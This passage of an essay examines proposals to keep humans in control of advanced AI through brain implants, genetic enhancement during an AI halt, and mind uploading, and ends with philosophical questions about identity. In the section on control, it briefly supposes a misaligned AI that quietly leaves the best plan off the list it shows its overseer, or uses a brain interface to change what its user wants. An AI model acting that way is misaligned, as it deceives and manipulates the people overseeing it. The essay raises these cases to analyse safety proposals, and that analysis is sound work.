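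Altman used the word "merge" loosely. He thought it might mean electrodes in the brain or a very close friendship with a chatbot, and that the merge had already begun with phones and social media feeds. Of these, only the electrodes could produce a merger in the strict sense. He was still using the word in June 2025, when he wrote that "the merge happens slowly" (TechRadar, *We are past the event horizon*). On 1 May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people" rather than entities to replace them. The Nation (2026) contrasts that reassurance with the 2017 essay, in which he did not expect humanity to keep its present form for long.

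There is also a political case for merger. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* says that strict limits would take unprecedented government surveillance and coercion, and that we will probably take the risk instead. It doubts that humans could then keep their grasp on the world without new technologies, and expects one of them to be a faster fusion of man and machine.

### What the companies have built

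Neuralink's trials so far aim to help people with paralysis or lost speech. Vance's magazine profile *The Merge*, which shares its title with Altman's essay, describes the operation on Noland Arbaugh, who received the first implant in January 2024. A surgeon removed a circle of his skull, and a robot sewed threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, can now move a cursor by thinking about it.

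On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to start a pivotal trial, a late-stage trial that can support an application to sell a device. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that the trial will test whether people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, can use the implant to run digital devices. The company counts more than 30 participants to date. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (2026) stresses that the implant is still experimental and that Neuralink has not announced how many people will take part or how long the trial will last. PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026), which covers only part of the public record, puts Neuralink's funding at $1.24 billion, including $650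 million announced in June 2025.

Merge Labs took its name, and apparently its ambition, from the idea of human-machine merger. Sam Altman co-founded it in a personal capacity, and OpenAI joined its first funding round in January 2026. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) puts the round at $252 million according to Bloomberg, or $250 million according to TechCrunch's source. TechInformed's *OpenAI backs Merge Labs in 250m seed round led by Sam Altman* adds a reported valuation of about $850 million. Its headline says Altman led the round, while MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Backs Merge Labs in Push Toward Brain-Computer Interfaces* says OpenAI did. OpenAI has confirmed only that it took part.

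In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI promised to collaborate on AI models for the research and called interfaces a "natural, human-centered way for anyone to seamlessly interact with AI". It did not claim that the interface would protect anyone from AI, which had been the point of merging in 2017. By October 2026, Merge Labs had still not said publicly what medical or commercial uses it had in mind, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026).

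### Ten bits per second

For merger to work as Musk described it, the interface must transmit a person's thoughts much faster than fingers can. Measured rates have improved. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* cites a 2017 Stanford study in which three participants reached 1.4 to 3.7 bits per second, and reports Musk's forecast that Neuralink would beat the record by orders of magnitude. On 2 October 2026 Neuralink claimed a new cursor-control record of 11.32 bits per second and said, in a post that ETV Bharat (2026) reproduces, that this was better than most able-bodied people can do. Nobody has independently checked the comparison. An able-bodied person with a mouse averages 8 to 10 bits per second, according to Neuralink's own figures, collected in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026).

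Part of the gain came from software that Neuralink trained on more than 50,000 hours of its participants' recordings. Łysoń (2026) equates this to over 5.7 years of uninterrupted brain activity in *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki*. Some users now recalibrate for ten minutes a week instead of ten minutes a day.

Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a participant who typed 22 words a minute by trying to move his fingers, with 1.6 per cent of the words wrong. Neuralink reports up to 40 words a minute from participants who imagine moving ten fingers. Speech implants have become very accurate, and *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a man who used one independently every day for two years. These implants matter enormously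 to people who can't speak or move, but they bring them up to roughly the speed of everyone else, and merger requires going far beyond that.

A faster interface may not let people communicate much faster. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, although our senses take in about a billion. Their measure counts only what changes the outcome of a task. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, illustrates this with typing, where pressing a different key counts as information but pressing the same key harder does not. Typing, movement, perception and memory all run at around the same rate, even though they use different parts of the body and different abilities. Musk had treated ten bits per second as the speed of a person's thumbs, but on Zheng and Meister's account it is closer to a limit of the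 person as a whole. Scientific American reports Meister's view that even with his brain wired to a computer, Musk could communicate with it no faster than by telephone.

Language models don't have this limit. A model that writes 100 tokens (chunks of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word) per second produces about 75 words a second, or 4,500 a minute. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so at five characters a word, the model's output carries about 375 bits per second.

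| Who or what | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing implant, faster participant (Scientific American) | 22 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink typing, best reported (Tesla Mag) | 40 | 3.3 |
| Very fast typist | 120 | 10 |
| Neuralink cursor record (ETV Bharat) | none (cursor task) | 11.3 |
| One language model at 100 tokens per second | 4,500 | 375 |
| A thousand copies of it | 4.5 million | 375,000 |

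The cursor figure comes from hitting targets on a screen, so it is only roughly comparable with the others. A person who contributes 10 bits per second alongside one such model supplies 2.6 per cent of their joint output. If the model runs as a thousand copies, the person's share falls to 0.003 per cent. A better interface doesn't change these shares, because it can't transmit choices the person hasn't made.

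Neuralink's competitors give higher numbers. Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, writing for the interface company Paradromics, puts the human bottleneck at under 50 bits per second. That would raise the person's share to at most 12 per cent with one copy of the model, and it would still be negligible with a thousand copies. Paradromics' *Think Fast* claims over 200 bits per second for the company's device on its own benchmark. Jiang's analysis suggests how a device's rate could exceed its user's. An interface can record many signals, and software can decode some of them, but the person means to say only a few. A word may be active in someone's brain because they are reading it silently or have just decided not to use it. They have to select and confirm it before it counts as communication. Software that predicts the next word can reduce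 this work, but at high speeds confirmation becomes the bottleneck.

Jiang does not rule out gains from merger. All the existing measurements come from people acting through ordinary bodies, and there might be a faster internal stream of plans or meanings that the body never expresses. Nobody has measured such a stream, so whether it exists and how fast it runs are open empirical questions. Musk's forecast of gains by orders of magnitude depends on it being very fast.

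### Bostrom's objections

Bostrom objected to the idea before Neuralink existed. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he argued that brain surgery is dangerous and that a healthy person can get most of the benefits of an implant from a device outside the skull. He also thought the main limit was how fast the brain can interpret data, not how fast it can receive it. The retina already transmits nearly 10 million bits per second, and a large part of the brain interprets them. At that rate, one eye could take in the combined text output of more than 26,000 language models of the kind in the table, but someone who reads 250 words a minute needs 18 minutes to read what one of them writes in a minute. To think faster, we would have to upgrade the parts of the brain that interpret the data, which is nearly all of it. Bostrom concluded that we would need a prosthesis for the whole brain, which he considered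 another name for artificial general intelligence.

The objection about surgery may be temporary. Bridge Neurotech, which shares its origins with Merge Labs, is developing a wearable device that uses ultrasound to track brain activity through blood flow. Its founder told Infobae that nobody really wants a hole in the head. But blood flow changes over seconds, while neurons fire in milliseconds, so the device may be much slower than one that requires surgery.

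Musk's supporters can also reply that Bostrom's point about the retina misses their concern, since Musk worried mainly about output. That was a fair reply in 2017, but Zheng and Meister's work has weakened it by finding a bottleneck in output too. Another reply is that the brain might gradually learn to use a permanent link, much as a child learns to use its hands. Bostrom considered this and thought it an unlikely way to reach superintelligence. Brains don't store information in a common format, so each person would have to learn to use the link separately, and the AI would presumably keep improving in the meantime.

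### Who controls the joint system

An implant would give a person little extra control over an AI, even if these figures don't matter. A defender of merger could argue that they don't, since the head of a large company reads a tiny share of what the staff write and still runs the company. Ten bits are enough to choose among 1,024 plans, and a person could do that every second. But the AI would write the list of plans and describe what each would do. A person with a keyboard could direct an aligned AI almost as well as a person with an implant, and the implant wouldn't help anyone notice that a misaligned AI had left the best plan off the list.

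An early version of the arrangement already exists. In October 2026, Neuralink engineers spent 72 hours with a trial participant who had lost his speech, and built him a prototype that responds when he thinks "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task. An agent running on Grok, the model made by Musk's company xAI, then carries out the task on his computer by itself. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* report on the visit, the company presents this as an early example of what a faster link would make possible. The prototype may make him much more independent. But after he gives the instruction, Grok makes nearly all the decisions, as an AI agent does for anyone who uses one.

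Altman argued in 2017 that the merge had already begun, because phones tell us what to do and feeds determine how we feel. He admitted that he had "a very hard time resisting what the algorithms want me to do". These examples are awkward for his argument because in them the machine mostly controls the person. A device that could write to the brain as well as read it would give a badly aligned AI a more direct way to change what its human partner wants. Altman hoped for "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else", but an AI that cares about everyone's well-being is already most of what alignment researchers are trying to build, so merger presupposes a solution to the problem it was meant to avoid.

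Interfaces might still help with alignment in a more modest way. Jiang lists error signals and emotional states among the things a device could detect before the person reports them. An AI trained partly on such signals might detect sooner that it had done something its user disliked. It would have to treat these signals with care, because they may show a preference that the person would reject on reflection.

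Merger also has to arrive in time. Neuralink took more than seven years to reach its first patient and nearly three more to get permission for a pivotal trial. By Infobae's count, only about a hundred people worldwide had received an implanted interface in a trial by October 2026. Even if the technology were ready, an AI working alone could act faster than one that waits for a human partner, so somebody would have to hold back the unmerged systems. Merger as a safety measure therefore depends on AI progress slowing, at least for AI that works alone.

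Its advocates have only partly acted on this. Musk signed the March 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and founded xAI the same year. Altman wrote in 2017 that the process probably could not be stopped, but ended his essay by calling for worldwide coordination. Both went on to run companies that build the systems humans would have to keep up with. If AI is coming regardless, they can consistently build both the AI and the interface, but their plan then depends on the interface being ready first.

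### Halting AI to raise human intelligence

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They call first for an international ban on developing it, under which nobody could run more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without monitoring. A ban would gain time but leave alignment unsolved, and in the book and in related remarks they have suggested that enhanced humans might solve it.

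Engineers usually learn from their failures, but nobody would be alive to learn from a superintelligence that had killed everyone, so the first serious attempt has to succeed. Yudkowsky doubts that today's researchers can tell a plan that will work from one that only looks sound. He wants people intelligent enough to notice when their own ideas will fail. Handing the problem to an AI would be circular, because we would have to trust the AI before believing its answer. An enhanced person at least begins with human motives. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called this general approach "augmentation" and warned that good motives might not survive a large increase in ability. The same reasoning leads some people to favour uploading.

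Genetic selection is the route with the clearest arithmetic. Suppose that a couple has n embryos from fertility treatment and picks the one with the highest predicted intelligence. Bostrom's estimates assume that the predictions for one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. The average gain is then

gain = k × 7.5 points,

where k is the number of standard deviations by which the best of n random draws usually exceeds the mean. For ten embryos, k is 1.54 and the gain is 11.5 points. For a hundred, k is 2.51 and the gain is 18.8, so ten times as many embryos don't even double it. The result also depends on how well geneticists can predict intelligence. If they captured only a tenth of the variation that Bostrom assumed, the spread in predictions would shrink to about 2.4 points, and choosing the best of ten would gain less than 4.

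Gains of that size would not produce researchers beyond the present human range, except perhaps where both parents were already exceptional. Larger gains would require either editing many genes at once or what Bostrom calls iterated embryo selection. In this procedure, which is still only a proposal, technicians would make eggs and sperm from the cells of a selected embryo, combine them into new embryos, and select again, repeating the process for several generations in the laboratory before any child was born.

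The children would then have to grow up, and Bostrom allowed at least twenty years for that. If the techniques took ten years to develop and the first children started research at 22, they would start in about 2059 and still have to solve alignment. A plan that relies on children therefore needs a halt of thirty years or more. Genetic enhancement of adults would avoid most of the wait, but intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants, most with tiny effects, and doctors would have to edit many of them in a large share of the cells in a fully developed brain.

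Without the halt, enhancement might do harm, because more intelligent people could also build superintelligence sooner. Bostrom thought in 2014 that enhancement could still help on balance, since foresight helps in controlling a superintelligence, while ordinary engineering can get a long way by trial and error. Yudkowsky and Soares don't rely on this; they campaign for the halt and would have governments enforce it by military action if necessary, even if people die as a result. Of the advocates discussed here, they come closest to doing what their argument requires, although their institute does no biology and others would have to develop the enhancement.

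### The charge of eugenics

Torres accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of "digital eugenics" in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*. Torres argues that traditional eugenicists wanted to improve the human species, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want superior posthumans to usurp it. Among other evidence, Torres cites a conversation in which Yudkowsky wondered "whether it’s ethical for humans to have human children" if they could have transhuman ones instead. Yudkowsky compared choosing human children in that case to deliberately having a "very crippled child". Torres finds the language deeply offensive and the thought behind it eugenic.

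The charge is mostly about where Yudkowsky and Soares hope humanity will end up, and Torres does not discuss the plan to enhance people during a halt. That plan would not replace anyone, since the enhanced researchers would be a few humans among billions. But choosing embryos for intelligence means deciding who will exist based on a trait that earlier eugenicists also prized, so calling it eugenics is hardly a smear.

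Some defenders of genetic choice accept the label "eugenics". The philosopher Nicholas Agar titled his 2004 book *Liberal Eugenics* and argued that parents should be free to choose by their own values. Yudkowsky partly agrees. In the same conversation, he saw a case for letting an existing person take eternal youth and refuse the brain upgrades. He did not extend that tolerance to parents who want an ordinary child, though a liberal defence of enhancement would have to.

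The enhancement plan also strains the liberal defence because Agar's parents choose for the sake of the child and the family, whereas the plan is to have these children do a job that its authors believe everyone's survival may depend on. A government that agreed would have a strong motive to press parents into taking part, and later to press the children into the right career. Adult volunteers could at least decide for themselves, which is a good reason to prefer techniques that work on adults, if there are any. A secure halt would also help, because nobody would need to hurry.

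Torres also claims that Yudkowsky and Soares want superintelligence as soon as possible and conceal this in the book. The evidence includes a footnote in a 2024 report from their institute, which calls it tragic if humanity never builds smarter-than-human systems. But the same footnote adds that humanity should build them "only once we know how to do so safely". Yudkowsky and Soares might also wait a generation for the right researchers to grow up, so they are not in much of a hurry. The footnote still supports Torres's broader point that Yudkowsky and Soares want the halt to end one day and that a reader of the book could easily miss this.

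Torres also wants a halt, but a permanent one. Truthdig quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares a safety guarantee for a system that keeps rewriting itself to a perpetual motion machine. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that alignment is possible in principle but beyond us for now. If Yampolskiy is right that such a guarantee is impossible, enhanced researchers could at most confirm this and advise everyone to keep the ban.

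## Mind uploading as a route to safe AI, and whether the person survives it

Mind uploading would copy adults who already have the right skills, which avoids the wait for genetically enhanced children to grow up. If it worked, a copied alignment researcher could run faster than the living one and work alongside hundreds of duplicates. The copy would also start with human motives, which nobody yet knows how to give an AI built from scratch. But the scanning methods that capture enough detail destroy the brain, so the original researcher may not survive.

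### From a brain to a program

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set out the roadmap that later work builds on. They distinguish a simulation, which reproduces a system's outward behaviour, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of that behaviour. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would probably invent an answer. An emulation of the diarist's brain would either recall the memory or report that it was gone.

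The work falls into five steps: preserving the brain, scanning it, reconstructing its wiring, modelling it and running the model.

Preserving the brain is probably the most advanced step in uploading. Chemical fixatives hold the tissue in place before it decays. In 2018 the Brain Preservation Foundation awarded a prize for preserving a pig's whole brain so well that researchers could still trace its synapses, the connections between neurons. That doesn't prove that fixed tissue keeps everything a memory depends on.

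For the scan, technicians cut the brain into slices tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and photograph them with electron microscopes. The experts at the 2007 Oxford workshop behind the roadmap broadly agreed that the images would have to resolve details of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. At a resolution of 10 nanometres in each direction, a cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ image points. At two bytes a point, a human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would fill 2.4 × 10²¹ bytes, or 2.4 trillion gigabytes. The best compression that Zanichelli and colleagues report, a factor of 128, would reduce this to about 19 billion gigabytes.

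Scanning is also slow. One American project plans to use two microscopes, each with 91 beams, to image up to ten cubic millimetres of mouse brain in five years. Imaging a whole mouse brain in the same time would take 40 to 50 of these microscopes, and a human brain more than 100,000.

In the reconstruction step, software traces each neuron from slice to slice and people correct its mistakes. The FlyWire project needed 33 person-years of proofreading for one fruit fly's brain. Costs have fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the roundworm *C. elegans*, mapped in the 1980s, to roughly $100 for recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and the actual cost would be higher because mammalian neurons are large and hard to trace.

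Modelling is the most uncertain step. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but little about how strongly they affect each other or how experience changes them. In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom assume that at some scale between atoms and the whole brain, modellers can ignore the finer details. They call this scale separation. Similarly, a programmer can emulate an old games console by reproducing its logic without simulating the electrons in its circuits. They thought brain emulation would be severely limited or infeasible without a suitable cut-off. Nobody has yet established where that cut-off lies. Most of the workshop participants put it somewhere between the firing of individual neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them, though two suspected that early emulations might have to track complexes of proteins.

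The main difficulties in running the model are memory and moving data between chips. Zanichelli and colleagues allow 15 to 30 kilobytes for each mouse neuron. If human neurons need the same, one human emulation would fill the memory of 4,500 to 9,000 Blackwell Ultra chips, Nvidia's largest in 2025. Under the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want, nobody could run such a machine without monitoring.

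By late 2025, researchers had complete wiring diagrams only for very small animals. The figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues, except for the human neuron count.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded in single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | All, in about ten datasets | About half the neurons |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, proofreading under way | About 80 per cent of the brain |
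| Fruit fly | 140,000 | All | Roughly the upper third of the brain |
| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2 per cent, only partly proofread | About 1 per cent |
| Human | 86 billion | About a millionth, with 104 neurons fully proofread | Tiny samples from patients |

Modellers need recordings from living brains to set and check their models. Technicians can spend decades scanning a preserved brain, but they don't have that long to record from a living one. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording in mammals to stay limited for the foreseeable future, so they want researchers to learn from small animals how a neuron's structure predicts its behaviour, then apply those rules to larger brains. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

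Wiring alone predicts a surprising amount about how the fruit fly's brain works. In 2024 Philip Shiu, who later co-wrote the report, and colleagues published a model of some 127,400 fly neurons and their 50 million connections. Each model neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. After the team tuned a single number, the overall strength of a synapse, 91 per cent of the model's 164 experimental predictions were correct. These were largely about feeding and grooming. But the model's neurons stay silent until someone stimulates them, and it omits most of the chemical signals that change how a brain works from hour to hour. No one has yet fully emulated even the roundworm, which has 302 neurons. One advanced model from 2024 covers 136 of them and reproduces a single kind of zigzag crawling.

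### The claim that a company had uploaded a fly

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video in which a virtual fly walked, groomed and fed beside an animation of its brain activity. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly".

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* describes how Eon joined Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body. When the virtual fly touches sugar, the matching sensory neurons fire, and the brain model runs for 15 milliseconds. Eon's software then reads a few hand-picked neurons and translates their activity into a command such as "walk forward" or "feed". Existing controllers for walking and feeding carry out the command. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do that work, and the demonstration includes none of them. A script with three rules (groom if dusty, feed if there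 is sugar, otherwise walk) would produce much the same video, so the video can't show whether the brain model is doing anything useful.

*The digital sphinx*, a paper in the journal *eLife*, makes the same point with an absurd experiment. Researchers trained a network to turn the activity of a model based on a worm's wiring into the movements of a fly's body, and the fly walked convincingly. One reviewer wrote that the paper's main aim was to dispel Eon's claims. Even Carboncopies, a group that promotes brain emulation, objected, asking in *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* for careful definitions and agreed criteria of success.

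Eon had conceded much of this in its technical post, calling the visual activity in the video "somewhat decorative". Andregg told The Verge that he did not think of uploading as binary. But if a model this simple counts as a partial upload, so does Shiu's 2024 model. Eon's demonstration did not include the much better test in the 2008 roadmap, which is to train an animal before scanning it and check whether the emulation remembers what the animal learned.

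### Why uploads might be safer

The idea of reaching advanced AI through uploads is much older than these results. In a 1994 article for *Extropy*, Robin Hanson explored a world in which uploads come first, and when Bostrom recommended early superintelligence in 2002, he allowed for reaching it through uploading. According to *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, an abstract by Anna Salamon, the vast majority of people at a 2009 workshop thought emulation would make the arrival of AGI safer. The poll was informal, and the attendees were not a random sample.

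Salamon made a fuller case in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman. She did not expect emulation to replace AI permanently. She argued that if living researchers can design an AGI, emulated ones can do it faster, so a world with uploads will either build one or somehow stop the research for good. She thought uploads would probably improve the odds that AGI goes well.

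She argued first that uploads would be relatively well understood, because they would have roughly human values and psychologists have long studied people. Society could therefore choose the volunteers carefully and prepare institutions for them in advance. Uploads might also have much more time to work on safety. The United States was about four years ahead of its nearest rival in building the atomic bomb. If a country with a similar lead ran its uploads at a thousand times human speed, they would experience 4,000 years in that time.

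Uploads could also keep up with the AI systems they were testing. When computers become ten times faster, a biological supervisor has a tenth of the time to notice that an AI is misbehaving, but an uploaded supervisor on the same hardware thinks ten times faster too. And because uploads could be immortal, they may care more about disasters a century away.

Turchin's *First human upload as AI Nanny* proposes a more active job for the first upload, as part of a guardian that would prevent dangerous AI without being superintelligent. The guardian would be built from some combination of imperfect uploads, enhanced humans and narrow AI. If it worked, the world might not need an aligned superintelligence for a long time. In its announcement of the fly, Eon Systems (2026) promised an upload that is "aligned, with your values, memories, relationships, and moral intuitions" and fast enough to keep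 up with AI.

### What a world of uploads might be like

A society of uploads could be inhumane even if each upload had human motives. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) is the most detailed account of a world of emulations, which he calls ems. He expects employers to copy a few hundred of the most productive people in enormous numbers. In his scenario, competition drives wages down to about the cost of the hardware an em runs on. Most ems work most of the time, and many exist only for a task of a few hours. A typical em thinks about a thousand times faster than a human, and the economy may double every month or so. Ordinary humans can no longer earn a living and depend on investments they made beforehand. Hanson expects this era to last only a year or two, which a typical em would experience as one or two thousand years.

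Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, considered similar beings in his 2021 essay *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*. He thought they could live without disease or material want, and that researchers could learn far more about human behaviour by observing copies of the same person in different circumstances. But someone who controls a virtual world can also fix its rules permanently, so an ageless dictator could rule people who could not remove him. Karnofsky's essays treat AI that automates scientific research as a likely route to digital people, in which case they would arrive too late to make that AI safe.

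### Partial results, altered copies and timing

Emulation research could make things worse if it only partly succeeds. A company that only partly understood how the brain learns could not upload anyone, but it might build a more powerful AI. Salamon herself raised this problem. Emulation needs better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and all three also speed up AI modelled loosely on the brain. She thought neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck, so extra money would help there. But neuroscience is also the part most useful to AI developers, who would gain far more from an account of how the brain learns than from a bare wiring diagram. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom feared that this kind of brain-inspired AI would be less safe than either faithful emulation or AI designed from scratch.

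Machine learning creates a similar problem inside an emulation project. Suppose developers can't measure how some neurons change with experience, so they train that part of the model until the whole system performs well. Many learning rules would produce good performance, but few would match the volunteer's own. The result might pass for her in a thirty-second conversation but become steadily less like her over a year. Each gap filled this way weakens the reason for trusting the upload, which was that it has a human mind.

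A faithful copy can also be changed afterwards. Eon lists both "editable" and "aligned" among the attractions of an upload. Salamon described saving a copy of an uploaded worker at her most productive and restoring that version whenever she began to feel differently. An oppressive government could use the same method to keep its officials loyal. An employer could also make thousands of slightly altered copies, keep the most productive, and repeat the process, which would do nothing to preserve kindness.

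Shulman (2012) wrote in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?* that it would be reassuring if the first widely used emulations were mentally stable, humane, and loyal to the existing order or the human population. As the title suggests, he did not assume they would be.

The measures that would make uploads trustworthy could be cruel. Salamon imagined restarting an uploaded person repeatedly to learn how she behaves, and fitting her into a carefully controlled role. If the upload is conscious, this is more control than any prison has had over its inmates. Salamon acknowledged that moral objections might rule out these methods, in which case uploads would lose some of their safety advantage.

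Timing is the most immediate difficulty. Sandberg and Bostrom listed AI among the technologies that might overtake emulation. According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, many fly neuroscientists had thought that uploading even a fly was decades away. Like brain implants and enhanced children, uploading can only serve as a safety measure if someone holds back AI in the meantime. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that reaching emulation first would probably make AI less dangerous when it arrived, but that humanity would then have to survive two upheavals. He thought this route attractive only to someone quite pessimistic about our ability to handle AI without emulation. Yudkowsky and Soares are that pessimistic, and the halt they want would give emulation some of the time it needs.

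### Whether the upload is the same person

Sandberg and Bostrom ranked the kinds of success in emulating a person's brain. An "individual brain emulation" behaves like that particular person and keeps most of her memories and skills. A "mind emulation" also has conscious experiences like hers. A "personal identity emulation" is a continuation of her, so before the scan she has as much self-interested reason to care about its future as about her own. They set the last two aside as too hard to test, and noted that even an atom-for-atom copy of a brain might not be the same person.

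Uploads that act on the right motives could solve alignment even if they were not conscious and every volunteer had died. But a person who hopes to escape death by uploading needs the emulation to be conscious and to be the same person she was.

Suppose a violinist undergoes a destructive scan, and the upload is conscious, remembers her first concert and plays as she did. Psychological-continuity theories, which go back to John Locke, hold that a person survives if someone later has that person's memories, character and intentions, connected to the earlier life in the right way. On most versions of this view, the violinist has survived as the upload.

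Biological theories of personal identity imply that the person does not survive uploading. The philosopher Eric Olson argues that each of us is a human animal, and that an animal lasts only as long as its life processes continue. On this view, the violinist is dead because the technicians preserved her brain and cut it into slices, and the upload is somebody else who remembers her life.

A harmless scanner would pose a problem for the psychological view. The violinist would get up from the table and go home while the upload woke in the computer, and both would have her memories. They can't both be her, because they are not each other, and most people would say that she is the one who went home. But the upload is exactly what it would have been if the scan had killed her, so it is hard to see why her death would make the upload her. A defender can stipulate that a person survives only if she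 has exactly one psychological successor. Then whether the upload is her depends on whether somebody else is still alive, which is odd. Derek Parfit concluded, more radically, that psychological connection gives us what we should care about in survival, and that having two such successors is not like dying, even if neither is strictly the same person.

David Chalmers set out the argument from the harmless scanner in his 2010 paper *The Singularity*, along with an argument for the opposite conclusion. In the second argument, surgeons replace 1 per cent of a man's brain each month with circuits that do the same job. He stays awake and notices no difference. After 100 months, his brain is entirely artificial. It seems implausible that he died in any one month, and if he survived every month, he survived the whole process. Chalmers thought gradual uploading was the safest form of uploading.

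This argument is persuasive but not decisive. A series of small changes can destroy something even if no single change does, as when someone removes a heap of sand one grain at a time. A biological theorist can say that the man was alive with a few artificial parts and dead once the surgeons had replaced the organ that kept his body running, even if no particular month marks the change. If gradual replacement does preserve him, it is also hard to say why faster replacement would not, yet surgeons who finished in 100 minutes, or 100 milliseconds, would be doing something very close to a destructive scan.

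Most philosophers who take a side think that uploading kills the person. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which David Bourget and Chalmers ran among professional philosophers, 54.2 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that a person whose brain is replaced by a digital emulation dies, while 27.5 per cent favoured survival. About 44 per cent favoured psychological views of identity and 19 per cent biological ones, so biological theorists are too few to explain how many answered "death". Some of those who gave that answer may have doubted that a computer could be conscious, and evidence about digital consciousness could change their answer.

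Asking uploads cannot settle whether the original person survives. An upload will remember agreeing to the scan and then waking up, so it will sincerely report that it survived, whether or not the original person did. Reports from early uploads would reassure people considering the procedure without giving them evidence that they would survive it.

### If everyone chooses to upload

In March 2018, *MIT Technology Review* reported that a startup called Nectome planned to pump preservative into the arteries of terminally ill customers under anaesthesia, in the hope that someone could later upload them. Its co-founder described the procedure as "100 percent fatal". Sam Altman was among 25 people who had each paid a refundable $10,000 deposit to join the waiting list, and he told the magazine that he assumed his brain would be uploaded to the cloud.

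Suppose the technology works and all eight billion people alive choose a destructive scan. Nobody dies if psychological continuity is enough for survival, but if we are animals, all eight billion die, and *Homo sapiens* with them. People who agreed on every physical fact about the scans could still disagree about which of these had happened. The loss of the species would be what Torres calls terminal extinction, but not final extinction as long as the uploads count as successors. It would also be normative extinction, another of Torres's terms, if the uploads felt nothing.

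In this scenario, nobody intends a death, because the technicians and their customers both believe that the customers will wake up in the computer. If they are wrong, the customers' consent counts for less, since they agreed to be moved, not to die. Someone who understands the dispute over whether people survive uploading, and accepts the risk, has consented to much more.

Uncertainty about identity also differs from the usual uncertainty about a medical procedure. If an operation kills half its patients, performing it on eight billion people would kill about four billion, and doctors would notice the deaths long before then. If someone thinks there is an even chance that destructive uploading is death, the expected number of deaths from uploading eight billion people is also four billion. But the actual number would be either eight billion or zero, and no trial would reveal which.

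People could greatly reduce how much they risk losing by waiting to upload until the last month before they would have died anyway. At Bostrom's figure of about 40 years of life lost per person, eight billion sudden deaths would mean losing 320 billion years of life. If everyone waited, the loss on the biological view would be under 700 million years, almost 500 times smaller. On the psychological view, they would still gain everything uploading has to offer. Almost nobody would have died early, though the human species might still end eventually if people stopped having biological children.

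The safety plan requires only a few researchers, but they would have to upload while at their best rather than in old age. Economic pressure could lead far more people to upload early. In Hanson's scenario, living people think a thousand times more slowly than their uploaded competitors and can't earn a wage, so those without savings might upload decades before they were due to die.

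## The conditions AI-risk thinkers set for artificial successors

Yudkowsky, Bostrom and several other writers on AI risk would welcome some machine civilisations and dread others, depending on whether the machines are aligned. A successor counts as aligned if it pursues goals that humanity would want it to pursue, even if it no longer takes orders from anyone. Yudkowsky and Bostrom expect most AIs built from scratch to make terrible successors, because such an AI would start with whatever goals its training happened to produce, whereas an upload would start with a human being's motives.

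### Strange beings with familiar values

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky has no problem with a galaxy full of beings who look nothing like him and enjoy things he can't imagine, and he expects one if things go right. But he thinks the goals shaping that future must derive, reliably and in detail, from human morality and from our standards for revising it. Otherwise, he thinks, the future will "contain almost nothing of worth".

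Yudkowsky's examples each keep nearly everything humans value and leave out one thing. A superintelligence that lacked only boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. One that cared about feelings but not about what they refer to would feel that it had made discoveries and helped friends without doing either. One that valued everything except experience would make real discoveries that nobody was there to enjoy, though he admits he isn't sure this last case is possible.

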